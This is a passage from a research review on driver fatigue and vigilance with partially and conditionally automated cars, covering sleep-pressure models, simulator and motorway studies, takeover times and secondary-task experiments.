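Theta power is not a simple alternative, because sources interpret a rise in it differently. Figalová's team treats a rise in frontal theta as a sign of higher workload. *The eego™ sports project showcase*, a page by the brain-wave equipment manufacturer ANT Neuro about the Swedish day and night motorway study, describes theta as increasing when the body prepares for sleep.

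A further measurement could decide between the readings in each case:

| Finding with automation on | Possible reading | Measurement that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Slower DRT responses | Higher workload | Higher heart rate and lower RMSSD, with higher ratings of effort |
| Slower DRT responses | Lower vigilance | Hazard detection that worsens with time, without signs of greater effort |
| Slower DRT responses | More attention to the road | More looks at traffic and better hazard detection |
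| Slower DRT responses | Drowsiness | Longer eyelid closures and higher KSS ratings |
| Higher alpha power | Drowsiness | Longer eyelid closures and slow rolling eye movements |
| Higher alpha power | Awake but not attending | Normal eyelids, missed hazards and reports of mind-wandering when asked |
| Higher alpha power | Less movement | No difference once hand movements are matched |

Several of these interpretations can apply to the same driver at different times. She might find an unfamiliar car demanding for the first ten minutes and boring after forty, and respond slowly in both periods for opposite reasons.

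### Forty-one studies combined

Vasta and Biondi searched for studies published between 2010 and May 2024 that compared Level 2 with manual driving. They found 41, of which 19 took place on roads or tracks and 22 in simulators. To combine results from different measures, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, so that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table reverses their signs where necessary so that a positive number always means the measure was higher with automation.

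| Outcome | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload from self-ratings | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Workload from physiological measures | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload from behavioural measures | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Looking away from driving-related areas | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Secondary tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
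| Secondary tasks, on the road | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Secondary tasks, in simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |

The total of 1,482 participants is probably too high. It is the sum of the sample sizes in the paper's tables, which count the 71 interstate drivers three times (under Lohani, McDonnell and Biondi) and the group of 30 twice. If these are the same people each time, the studies had about 1,310 different participants, and the interstate drivers may have influenced the workload result more than a single group should.

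Overall, workload did not differ between the modes, and the narrow confidence interval makes a large average difference unlikely. But the average combines measures that move in opposite directions. In the experiment by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, the drivers' ratings count as lower workload with automation, while their weaker brain responses to the tones count as higher workload. Combining the two brings the average closer to zero, although both results indicate that automation had an effect. The video signs of fatigue in Cooper's study also count as a workload measure. The lack of an average difference is therefore weak evidence about fatigue.

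Nearly all of the behavioural measures are reaction times from the detection response task, so the slight increase in that row of the table is as ambiguous as any slow button press. Vasta and Biondi also doubt that the increase is robust, because only two of the eight studies behind it found a significant effect. Less precise studies tended to find larger effects, which suggests that researchers left some null results unpublished.

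Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis pooled average differences between the driving modes and discussed changes within a drive only in prose. They found the results on time too mixed to support any particular conclusion. Pooling these changes would require each team to publish reaction times by period for both modes, or at least the interaction between mode and time with its standard error.

The finding about where drivers look is firmer. With automation on, drivers looked less at the road and mirrors and more at the instrument panel and other places, by about half a standard deviation. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in these results and no significant difference between roads and simulators. They suggest that drivers look around to relieve boredom. That would fit underload, but drivers who no longer have to steer may also look away just because they can. The time course could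 help distinguish these explanations, since boredom should build up during a drive, while the freedom to look away is there from the start. Vasta and Biondi describe one simulator study, by Miller and Boyle, in which glances away from the road grew longer over a 40-minute drive with automation but not over a manual one.

The overall increase in secondary tasks under partial automation comes mainly from three simulator samples, and the difference on real roads was not significant. In many of the road studies, researchers sat in the car or restricted phone use, so participants had little chance to do such tasks. In the two road studies that compared experienced users of partial automation with beginners, only the experienced drivers did more secondary tasks when the automation was on.

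## Is the cause the automation or a lack of sleep?

The interstate drivers in Lohani's experiment had all slept at least six hours, but many people who use partial automation on the way to work have slept less. According to *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, nearly a third of Americans sleep six hours or fewer a night. How much more sleep would help depends on whether automation makes anyone drowsy or only people who are already tired. Experiments that vary both sleep and automation suggest that lost sleep and driving at night contribute more to drowsiness than automation does, and that automation adds most when the driver is already tired.

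### Sleep pressure, the body clock and stimulation

Sleep researchers usually explain sleepiness with the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in the early 1980s. Process S is sleep pressure, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. Process C is the body clock, a daily rhythm that continues however much the person has slept. Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, recounts how experiments showed that slow brain waves, the usual sign of sleep pressure, decline exponentially during a night's sleep:

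pressure left = pressure at bedtime × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is hours of sleep and τ is a time constant, typically about four hours. With that value, eight hours of sleep leave 14 per cent of the bedtime sleep pressure and six hours leave 22 per cent, so someone who sleeps six hours starts the day with about two thirds more sleep pressure than someone who sleeps eight.

The body clock opposes sleep pressure during the day. George (2017), in *The psycho-sensory wake drive*, describes the clock's support for wakefulness as peaking in mid-morning and mid-evening, dipping in the afternoon and falling steeply at night. At four in the morning, a driver who has been up since breakfast has high sleep pressure and almost no help from the clock. *Treatise on an alternative perspective on the two-process model of sleep regulation* describes the two-process model as essentially unchanged in concept after forty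 years, although Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, discusses human findings that don't fit it.

The two processes can't explain why a student struggles to stay awake in a dull afternoon lecture and then parties past midnight. In the early 1990s, Murray Johns proposed another drive to stay awake, which comes from stimulation such as upright posture, muscle activity and things to look at. George adds thoughts and emotions as sources, and supports the idea with results from two standard sleep tests. People lie in a dark room and try to fall asleep in the first test, and sit in dim light and try to stay awake in the second. On the same day, some people seem very sleepy on the first test and very alert on the second.

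A simple way to combine the three influences is

net sleepiness = S − C − A

where A is the wake drive from stimulation. Suppose that a driver shows signs of falling asleep when her net sleepiness is above zero, and that steering gives her 4 units of stimulation and monitoring gives her 2. On a rested morning, S − C is 1, so she is at −3 when she steers and −1 when she monitors, and shows no signs either way. After a short night S − C is 3. Now she is at −1 when she steers and +1 when she monitors, so the signs appear only with automation.

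These numbers are invented, and George warns that there is no known way to measure the absolute strength of these drives. In the example, automation removed the same 2 units on both days, so an effect that shows up only in tired people can come from a change that happens to everyone.

### What unmasking predicts for a rested driver

According to the unmasking hypothesis, steering hides sleepiness that a driver already has, and a dull task such as monitoring reveals it without creating any. Johns's wake drive is slightly different because it treats stimulation as opposing sleep, not just hiding the need for it. Passive fatigue differs from both because the monitoring itself produces it.

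A good test would be to study a driver who regularly sleeps eight hours and sets off in mid-morning. If monitoring only unmasks existing sleepiness, she has very little to unmask, and an hour of supervising should leave her about as alert as an hour of steering. If monitoring itself causes passive fatigue, she should become increasingly listless and disengaged as the drive goes on, though her eyelids may look normal.

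Another check is to give the driver the same reaction test just after steering and just after monitoring. The test is equally stimulating both times and her need for sleep is the same, so under strict unmasking her results should match. If monitoring has tired her, they should be worse after monitoring, at least until the change of task revives her. These predictions are inferred from the two explanations, and none of the experiments below tested all of them.

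Self-ratings of sleepiness are less useful for telling the two causes apart. *Alcohol-Induced Sleepiness and Memory Function*, a review, notes that people often judge themselves sleepier in boring situations, so a higher rating after automated driving could partly reflect boredom. The review adds that people who have slept too little for a long time may forget what full alertness feels like and underestimate their sleepiness.

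Dull driving without automation also makes rested people sleepier. In *The Effect of Partial Sleep Deprivation and Time-on-Task*, Cellini, Bruno and colleagues (2023) had 22 young adults steer along a monotonous simulated motorway for 50 minutes, once after about eight and a half hours in bed and once after five. On a ten-point version of the KSS, they averaged 4.2 after the full night and 5.9 after the short one. Their ratings and eye closure rose during both drives, and the rates of increase did not differ significantly.

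If monotony only revealed sleepiness caused by a lack of sleep, sleepiness should have risen faster after the short night. However, everyone drove between 1:30 and 4:30 in the afternoon, when the body clock lowers alertness, so even the rested drivers had some sleepiness to reveal. With 22 people, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

### Fifty-nine people on their usual sleep

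Erin Flynn-Evans and her colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center tested the unmasking hypothesis in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*. For two weeks, 59 participants kept their normal habits while wrist monitors recorded their sleep, which averaged about six hours a night. Each then did two daytime drives of about 48 minutes in a dim, quiet laboratory, steering in one and monitoring the automation in the other, in random order.

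The simulated road was flat and monotonous, with light traffic. In both drives, participants kept their hands on the wheel and pressed a button when they saw a road sign. A pedestrian crossed or a vehicle ahead braked six times, three of each. The automated car slowed for all of these by itself. Participants never had to take over, so the results can't show whether they would have been able to.

The team ran the experiment three times with different people, the second time as a replication and the third with music. After each drive, participants rated their sleepiness and took a five-minute PVT. A scorer who did not know which drive was which counted the slow rolling eye movements that mark the transition to sleep.

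| Average, monitoring against steering | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3, with music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rolling eye movements per drive | 14.5 against 5.0 | 6.9 against 0.8 | 5.8 against 0.8 |
| KSS after the drive | 6.9 against 5.4 | 6.6 against 5.5 | 5.9 against 4.7 |
| PVT lapses after the drive | 2.3 against 1.0 | 1.7 against 0.6 | 0.5 against 0.8 (not significant) |

The differences in KSS only just reached significance each time (p between 0.04 and 0.05), but three separate groups agree, which is reassuring. The lapse data in Study 1 come from only nine people, because the team lost the data for eight others through an administrative error and excluded two whose second drive ended early.

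Each person did both drives on the same day, after the same amount of sleep, so differences in sleep can't explain these results, and monitoring had an effect of its own. We don't yet know whether that effect was larger in people who had slept less, as the unmasking hypothesis predicts.

In Study 2, each extra hour of habitual sleep was associated with about 38 per cent fewer slow eye movements during monitoring (the coefficient is −0.48, and e^−0.48 is 0.62). In Study 1 the reduction was about 25 per cent but not significant, and in the music study there was no link. Weighting the three results by their precision gives a reduction of roughly 30 per cent per hour, with a 95 per cent interval from about 7 to 47 per cent. This supports the hypothesis that a lack of sleep contributes to drowsiness, though people who sleep less may also differ in other ways.

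None of the three studies found a significant link between sleep and slow eye movements when people steered. But in two of them, people averaged fewer than one slow eye movement per manual drive, so a link would have been hard to detect. The paper also doesn't report a test of whether the link differed between steering and monitoring.

Sleep loss may not account for the whole effect either. If each extra hour of sleep goes with 30 per cent fewer slow eye movements, someone who usually slept for eight hours would still have about half as many as someone who slept for six. In Study 2, that would be three or four per automated drive, against an average of 0.8 when steering. But few participants slept for close to eight hours, so this is a large extrapolation.

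The PVT results are hard to reconcile with strict unmasking. In the first two studies, people had more than twice as many lapses after monitoring as after steering, although the test was identical. Their need for sleep can't have differed much, so either the stimulation of steering lasted into the test or monitoring had tired them. A single five-minute test after each drive can't distinguish these explanations. A second test half an hour later might have done so, because the benefit of steering should have faded by then.

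### What music changed

Participants in the third study chose a musical artist or genre, removed songs they disliked and listened throughout both drives. Their lapses no longer differed between the modes, and their first slow eye movement did not come significantly sooner with automation. But they still made about seven times as many slow eye movements when monitoring as when steering, compared with eight times in Study 2, and they still felt sleepier after monitoring. The NASA team concluded that music is not a suitable way to keep a supervising driver alert.

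Even the improvement in lapses may not be due to the music. The team did not randomly assign people to drive with or without it, and a few people in the other groups usually slept for less than five hours, while nobody in the music group did. The music group might therefore have had fewer lapses even without music.

### A Swedish motorway by day and by night

The NASA studies had no well-rested comparison. *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* (Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues, 2021) compared manual and Level 2 driving on a Swedish motorway. Its 89 drivers drove by day after a full night's sleep or at night when short of sleep. According to the company ANT Neuro, each person drove for about two hours in each condition and had been awake since early morning before the night drives. Ahlström, who led the study, told the company that his institute always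 puts a professional safety driver with a second set of controls in the car.

Drivers rated themselves much sleepier at night, and their blinks, PERCLOS, pupil size and heart rate also indicated greater sleepiness. Automation had a small effect. Drivers using it rated themselves slightly sleepier, blinked for longer, and had smaller pupils, lower heart rates and more alpha and theta brain activity. High sleepiness came mainly from the night drives, and by day automation had little or no harmful effect on fatigue.

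Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing well-rested drivers, and its result favours unmasking. The drives were also more than twice as long as the NASA ones, so an effect of automation had plenty of time to develop. However, almost all of the measures detect sleepiness, so a driver with passive fatigue who kept her eyes open but stopped checking the car could have looked normal on most of them. Having a professional in the next seat may also have kept drivers more alert than they would be alone.

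"Night" in this experiment combines a long time awake, the low point of the body clock and darkness. The design can't separate their effects, so it doesn't show how a driver would perform at noon after four hours' sleep. Åkerstedt, Ingre and colleagues (2010) did find clear effects of night and of time on task when 13 people drove a moving-base simulator for six one-hour sessions spread over 24 hours, after eight or four hours of sleep.

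Ahlström told ANT Neuro that it is hard to predict whether more sleepiness will lead to more fatigue-related crashes, because a car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead may prevent some of the crashes a sleepy driver would otherwise have.

### Rested and tired in the same simulator

Kaufmann, Frühwirth and colleagues (2020), in *Driving and tiredness*, found a much larger effect of automation in rested people. Fifty participants each did two simulated drives of about 30 minutes, one manual and one automated, on a day when they were rested, and the same two on a day when they were tired. They counted as tired if they had been awake for at least 16 hours and were driving at their usual bedtime, or if they had lost at least half of the previous night's sleep. The paper gives no minimum amount of sleep for the rested state.

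Observers watched videos of the drives and recorded when a participant looked tired, struggled to stay awake or fell asleep. They counted participants as asleep if their eyes were closed for two seconds or more.

| Drives in which the participant fell asleep | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 3 of 49 (6%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |
| Automated | 9 of 48 (19%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |

The paper's table gives 23.7 per cent for rested drivers with automation. Its percentages imply a total of 187 drives, but the team analysed 197. The ten missing drives are rested automated ones with hardly any signs of tiredness. Including them lowers the figure to 19 per cent, which agrees with the "less than a fifth" in the paper's discussion. With the same correction, another third of the rested automated drives showed tiredness without sleep.

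Signs of tiredness also came sooner with automation. In rested people, observers first noticed them after about 12 minutes with automation and 18 minutes with manual steering. In tired people, they noticed them after about 8 minutes with automation and 13 minutes with manual steering. These averages include only the drives in which signs appeared, and fewer than half of the manual drives by rested people had any, so the real difference is probably larger.

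This evidence is about Level 3. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that automation may have bored participants, or may have let them give in to tiredness because nothing required them to stay awake. The second explanation would apply less to a Level 2 driver, who has to keep watching. A person who is steering also can't close her eyes for two seconds without risking running off the road, even in a simulator. The observers could see from the videos who was steering, which may have influenced what they counted as tiredness.

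### How much comes from each?

How much automation, sleep loss and their combination each contribute depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In Kaufmann's experiment, automation raised the share of drives in which the driver fell asleep by 13 percentage points in rested people and 28 in tired people. On this percentage-point scale, the combination adds 15 points beyond the sum of the two separate effects.

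The picture changes if each person falls asleep when net sleepiness passes a threshold, as in the equation with S, C and A. The function z, used earlier to calculate d′, then gives an estimate of how far each cause moved people towards the threshold:

| Change | Calculation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Automation, rested | z(0.19) − z(0.06) | 0.66 |
| Automation, tired | z(0.54) − z(0.26) | 0.74 |
| Sleep loss, manual | z(0.26) − z(0.06) | 0.90 |
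| Sleep loss, automated | z(0.54) − z(0.19) | 0.99 |

On this scale, automation has about the same effect on rested and tired people, and the effect of sleep loss is about a third larger. The extra 15 points appear because tired people start closer to the threshold. This is what one would expect if automation removes the same amount of stimulation from everyone. The estimates are rough, though, because only three rested people fell asleep while steering. One or two more would have changed the first and third rows considerably.

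The same reasoning can reconcile this experiment with the Swedish one. A real motorway provides more stimulation than a quiet simulator, so automation may remove some of it without bringing a rested driver close to sleep. This fits the earlier finding that simulators add the most sleepiness during the day. Having to watch the road may also have helped the Swedish drivers stay awake, although Figalová's track experiment did not show this effect.

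For drowsiness at Level 2, the Swedish result deserves the most weight because the study took place on a real road and varied both automation and sleep loss. Sleep loss and driving at night are the main causes of drowsiness, and automation makes it somewhat worse. The two simulator experiments suggest that automation contributes more when there is little else to keep the driver awake. They give no good reason to think that an hour of supervising automation makes a well-rested person sleepy on a busy road in the morning.

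That conclusion doesn't extend to missed hazards. Greenlee's drivers became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones within 40 minutes, and these three experiments don't show that more sleep would have prevented it. Passive fatigue could also develop in rested drivers without affecting their eyelids, although Ahlström, De Winkel and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for monitoring degraded driver performance*, say that the same methods can measure fatigue from underload and fatigue from lost sleep.

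Unmasking also makes it harder for drivers to judge their own state. A driver who has slept for five hours may feel reasonably alert while she steers through town to the motorway, because steering helps keep her awake. She then switches on the automation, partly because she feels fit to supervise it, and within seconds loses some of what was keeping her awake.

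## Does a fatigued supervisor respond worse when the automation fails?

A loss of alertness matters for safety only if it changes what the driver does when the automation fails. Goncalves's participants reported feeling sleepy after about 13 minutes, and Greenlee's missed more hazards within 40 minutes, but these self-ratings and button presses don't show how a tired driver handles a car that is about to hit something. The driver may react late, react in time but brake or steer badly, or not react at all. Fatigue could affect any one of these without affecting the others, so researchers need to measure them separately.

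Drivers in simulators brake a fraction of a second later if they have been watching automation than if they have been steering. Several experiments at Level 3 suggest that fatigue harms control of the car more than it delays the first reaction. In nearly all of these studies, researchers either sounded an alarm or gave drivers the wheel back before the emergency, so the results reveal little about failures that a driver has to notice unaided.

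### A van pulls out

In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013), Saxby, Matthews and colleagues tried to produce active and passive fatigue separately and compare their effects. Their first study had 108 students, 12 in each of nine groups, who drove for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. A third steered against gusts of wind, which should cause active fatigue. Another third watched a car that drove itself, which should cause passive fatigue, and the rest drove normally. The students watching the automation had to respond if a red diamond on the screen turned into an arrow, which would signal a failure, but the diamond never changed.

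Task engagement, a questionnaire score that combines energy, motivation and concentration, fell in all three conditions, most of all with automation (partial eta squared 0.74, against 0.32 in normal driving and 0.14 in the wind). Distress rose most in the wind. Engagement was lower after 50 minutes than after 10, but the team could not show that it fell faster with automation. Students who watched the automation reported focusing on the task about as much as those who drove normally, but found it less challenging.

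The second study tested whether this state affects driving. It divided 168 students into six groups of 28. Each student spent 10 or 30 minutes in one of the same three conditions, then drove manually for four minutes on a straight road without wind. About two and a half minutes into the manual drive, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

| Condition before the manual stretch | Average braking time (SD) | Average steering time (SD) |
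|---|---|---|
| Gusts of wind | 1.16 s (0.30) | 0.65 s (0.58) |
| Normal driving | 1.22 s (0.28) | Not stated |
| Automation | 1.38 s (0.35) | 1.02 s (0.73) |

Drivers took 0.16 seconds longer to brake after automation than after normal driving. This difference is about half a standard deviation, and a car at 110 km/h travels another five metres in that time. Steering times differed significantly only between the automation and wind conditions.

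Most of the 168 drivers hit the van. Those who had driven in the wind avoided it most often, and those who had watched the automation least often. None of the 28 who had watched the automation for 30 minutes avoided the van, but with so few drivers, the true chance of avoiding it could still be as high as 10 per cent. Because the emergency was so difficult, the results can show which condition left drivers worse prepared, but not how often tired drivers crash.

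Everyone had been steering and using the pedals for over two minutes when the van appeared, so the slower braking must reflect some effect that outlasted the automated drive, rather than a foot resting on the floor. *Dangerous intersections?*, a review of the group's simulator studies, also reports that the loss of alertness persists after drivers take over.

It is less certain that fatigue caused the delay. Fatigue should build up, so the delay should be longer after 30 minutes than after 10, but Saxby and colleagues report no effect of duration on braking times. Drivers may instead have needed more than two and a half minutes to get used to driving again. Fewer drivers avoided the van after 30 minutes than after 10, which suggests a build-up, but the numbers were too small for the team to include duration in its analysis of the crashes.

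Drivers who had watched the automation braked more slowly, but in the two minutes before the van appeared they kept a steadier course than drivers who had steered against the wind. The wind may have left the second group in the habit of making large corrections. A researcher who judged fitness to drive from lane position would therefore have wrongly rated the slower-braking group as fitter.

### When drivers can choose

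The students in Saxby's automation condition could not switch the automation off, whereas a car's owner can, and might use it only when she needs a rest. Neubauer and colleagues (2012) tested whether having this choice reduces drivers' fatigue. According to McWilliams and Ward, the experiment had 184 participants, who each drove for 35 minutes. Some drove manually throughout, while others could use automation if they wished. Of those with the option, 44 used it, for five minutes at a time, and 49 did not.

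Using the automation did not leave drivers less fatigued. Their engagement fell further and their distress rose more than among drivers without the option to use it. In the last part of the drive, the automation was unavailable and all the drivers faced an emergency. Those who had been given the option earlier were slower to start steering.

People's engagement before the drive predicted whether they would use the automation, so those who used it already differed from those who didn't. Comparing everyone who had the option with everyone who did not avoids this problem if the researchers assigned people at random. But 49 of the 93 people who had the option never switched the automation on. If having the option did not affect those 49, the delay among the 44 who used it would be about twice the difference between the groups. However, having to decide whether to use it may have distracted all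 93, and then less of the delay would be due to fatigue.

### Takeovers at Level 3

Most experiments on fatigue and takeovers simulate Level 3. In *Asleep at the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019) compared the effects of lost sleep with those of a long drive. *Tiredness and level 3*, a report by UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, describes the same experiment in more detail. Half of the 60 drivers had slept for five hours or less and drove in the evening without caffeine. The others had slept normally and drove by day. In each half, 15 people used automation and 15 drove manually.

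Trained observers watched the drivers' faces on video and rated their tiredness every five minutes. The researchers triggered the takeover alarm after about an hour for rested drivers, and for those short of sleep once they looked moderately tired, for example if their eyelids stayed closed for up to a second. Heavy rain began, the alarm sounded, and five seconds later the vehicle ahead braked from 120 to 80 km/h. The manual drivers heard a warning at the same point.

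| Response of the drivers with automation | Time after the alarm by which 90% had responded |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 1 s |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 3–4 s |
| Switched off the automation | 6–7 s |
| Looked at the wing mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s |

UDV treats glances at the mirror and speedometer as signs that a driver has understood the situation. By that standard, some drivers controlled the car for six seconds or more before they understood it. The standard is debatable, since a driver can see that the vehicle ahead is braking without looking at the speedometer. The reported delays also differ. UDV says that these glances came up to six seconds later than in manual driving, while Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, in the conference abstract *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, report that drivers first looked at the speedometer after 12.2 seconds with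 automation and 10.4 without, a difference of 1.8 seconds.

Sleep-deprived drivers took 3.2 seconds on average to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for rested drivers after their long drive. The slower reactions came from about 30 per cent of the sleep-deprived group, or four or five people. Once they had control, both groups dealt with the braking vehicle about as well as the manual drivers.

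All the drivers with automation were either short of sleep or near the end of a long drive, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of returning to manual control. UDV partly makes up for this by comparing the tired drivers with alert drivers from an earlier experiment, who took over while busy with an engaging task. Apart from the first look at the road, the tired drivers took about as long to respond as the distracted ones.

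In another Level 3 experiment, *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019), participants in a condition meant to encourage fatigue took over no worse after 60 minutes than those in a condition meant to keep them alert, although a quarter of the first group had shown strong signs of fatigue or fallen asleep. Those signs had mostly appeared between minutes 20 and 40, so some drivers may have recovered before the alarm. Coyne's thesis, *Merging psychology and technology* (2025), describes fatigue during automated driving as a series of peaks with brief recoveries in between. If that is typical, an alarm at a fixed minute will come between peaks for many drivers, and the average takeover will look better than it would at their worst moments. Waiting for signs of tiredness before sounding the alarm, as Vogelpohl's team did with its sleep-deprived drivers, avoids this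 problem.

Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity* that 50 minutes in a Level 3 simulator with nothing to do was enough to make drivers feel much more fatigued than a period of manual driving did. Eighty per cent of them experienced signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. The team also measured takeovers, but the abstract does not report the results, so these figures describe how drivers felt, not how they responded.

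*Driver Behaviour in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (Khan, 2025), a thesis by one of that paper's authors, did find that fatigue affected takeovers, making drivers' steering less stable but not changing how quickly they responded to the alarm. Another thesis, *Understanding the role of driver fatigue in takeover performance* (Zhao, 2026), estimated drivers' fatigue from thermal images of the face and radar readings of heartbeat and breathing. Drivers with higher estimates controlled the car more roughly after the alarm (r of about 0.49, or roughly a quarter of the variation). The estimates were much less closely related to reaction time.

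This pattern makes sense if reaching for the wheel at the sound of an alarm takes little thought, while choosing how hard to brake or steer depends on understanding the traffic. But not every study finds it. In a Level 3 simulator, about 30 people who watched films during the automated drives reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply after an hour than after ten minutes. *Effects of Task-Induced Fatigue in Prolonged Conditional Automated Driving* reports worse takeovers after 50 minutes among drivers who had been doing a monotonous monitoring task.

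### Drivers who never respond

An average reaction time leaves out drivers who never reacted. In Saxby's second study, 11 of the 168 drivers never braked and 22 never steered, and the team left them out of the corresponding averages. Some of those who did not steer will have braked instead. The paper doesn't report how many of these drivers were in each condition. If more of them came from the automation groups, the difference of 0.16 seconds understates the harm.

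A better measure is the share of drivers who have responded by each second after the emergency begins, because it also accounts for drivers who never respond. UDV plots its results this way, but its groups of 15 are too small to show much about the slowest drivers. If one tired driver in 100 failed to respond to an alarm, a group of 15 would include such a driver only about one time in seven.

Failing to respond also has milder consequences at Level 3. In Vogelpohl's experiment, if the driver didn't switch off the automation within ten seconds, the car would brake to a standstill or follow the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. A Level 2 car that hasn't detected a stopped lorry can't brake for it.

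### What the alarm does for the driver

At Level 2, the driver's response time has two parts:

response time = time to notice the failure + time to act on it

An alarm cuts the time a driver needs to notice the failure to almost nothing. It also rouses a drowsy driver just before the experimenter measures her response. The measured response time is then mostly the time she takes to act, which fatigue seems to lengthen only a little.

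Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) towards a stopped lorry that it has not detected. The driver can first tell that the car should be braking when the lorry is 180 metres, or six seconds, away. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop the car in about 64 metres, so she has 3.9 seconds to start braking.

If an alarm sounded at 180 metres and she took 1.4 seconds to brake, she would stop with about 74 metres to spare. The extra 0.16 seconds that Saxby's team measured would shorten that margin by five metres. If there were no alarm and she wasn't paying attention for the first three seconds, but then reacted in the same 1.4 seconds, she would start braking after 4.4 seconds and hit the lorry at about 54 km/h.

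Suppose an alert driver has lapses of this kind 5 per cent of the time and a tired driver 15 per cent. The tired driver is three times as likely to hit the lorry, but an experiment with an alarm would find no difference between them. A finding that fatigue barely affects takeover times therefore offers little reassurance about Level 2.

In other respects, drivers in Level 3 experiments can perform worse than supervising drivers would. UDV's participants knew that the car would always warn them and that they did not have to monitor it constantly, so they may have paid less attention to the road than a Level 2 driver should. They also needed time to put their hands back on the wheel, which a driver already holding it would not need. Level 3 response times are therefore not simply a lower limit for Level 2, because they omit the time to notice a silent failure but include some delays that a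 conscientious supervisor would not have.

The van event in Saxby's study resembles a Level 2 failure in one respect, because no alarm warned the drivers. But a van that suddenly pulls out attracts attention by itself, and the drivers were already steering. A tired supervisor has much less to notice when a Level 2 car gives no warning that it is failing to slow down.

Very little research directly tests how fatigued supervisors respond when the automation fails. In *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving* (2025), Pan, Logan and colleagues reviewed 29 experiments on automation at Level 2 or above. They criticise the research for testing too little on real roads, covering too narrow a range of takeover situations and not explaining how drowsiness affects takeovers. One plausible explanation is that drowsy drivers are slower to notice a problem,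 but an experiment that begins with an alarm can't test this.

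## Does a mild secondary task keep the driver alert or add distraction?

A car that can't warn its driver of a failure might still keep her attentive by asking her an occasional question. The questions should help drivers detect hazards if they lose vigilance because of underload, but should make them miss more if the cause is overload.

In 2023, Mishler and Chen tested these predictions directly for Level 2. People who answered eight general-knowledge questions during a 45-minute drive missed slightly fewer hazards than people who answered none, while questions about the road made no difference. In another Level 2 experiment, however, questions about the road helped most.

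### Eight questions in 45 minutes

The participants were 117 licensed drivers, averaging about 20 years old, who took part for course credit. They watched a video of a simulated automated drive on a desktop monitor. A vehicle passed in the opposite lane every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 vehicles crossed the centre line. Participants had five seconds to press the space bar when they saw one cross.

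Mishler and Chen randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group only watched for hazards. Another also heard, at unpredictable times, eight recorded general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year, and answered yes or no aloud. The third heard eight questions of similar length about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph, and had to look around to answer them.

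If drivers are underloaded, both kinds of question should help, and the road questions should help more because they are more engaging. If drivers are overloaded, both kinds should do harm, and the road questions should do more harm because they also occupy the eyes.

| Group | Hazards detected | Average misses out of 68 | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 94.5% | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| General knowledge | 98.0% | 1.4 | 7.4 |
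| Questions about the road | 94.5% | 3.7 | 8.4 |

Neither prediction was fully supported. The general-knowledge questions helped drivers detect hazards, which counts against overload, but the road questions did not help at all, which underload doesn't explain. Distress rose and engagement fell in all three groups, and neither these changes nor the workload ratings differed significantly between groups. The drivers who detected more hazards therefore did not clearly feel more engaged.

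Detection fell over time in every group, but the general-knowledge questions prevented some misses. In the group that answered them, detection fell only from the first quarter of the hazards to the second, whereas in the other two groups it kept falling into the third. Responses also slowed, from an average of 1.03 seconds in the first quarter to 1.11 in the last, and the questions made no significant difference to response times.

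The questions might have made people readier to press the key without helping them see any better. In that case false alarms should have risen too. The average false-alarm rate was about 2.7 per cent, which together with 94.5 per cent hits gives a d′ of about 3.5. To reach 98 per cent hits with the same d′, people would have had to raise their false alarms to about 7 per cent:

z(0.98) − z(0.07) ≈ 2.05 + 1.48 ≈ 3.5

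The groups did not differ significantly in false alarms, so a change in criterion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The general-knowledge group may have been better at telling hazards from harmless vehicles, or their minds may just have wandered less. Mishler and Chen warn that false alarms were few and varied widely between people, so these calculations are rough.

### Is a gain of two hazards worth having?

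The general-knowledge group caught about two more of the 68 hazards in each drive than the group without questions, and missed fewer than half as many. If the same rates held on the road, a driver who has to intervene once every 150 to 250 miles would catch one extra hazard every 4,400 to 7,300 miles, which for many people is less than a year's driving.

There is little reason to expect the same rates on the road, though. Hazards came about every 35 seconds, were all of one kind, and always appeared in the same lane. Participants sat at a keyboard and could not brake or steer. Mishler and Chen chose this setting to stay close to a classic vigilance task, and they recommend repeating the test in a driving simulator.

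The experiment also left out the most obvious cost of a question, because no question coincided with a hazard. The 98 per cent therefore describes how well people watched between questions. If s is the share of time that questions and answers take up, m the miss rate between them and q the miss rate during them, then

overall miss rate = (1 − s)m + sq

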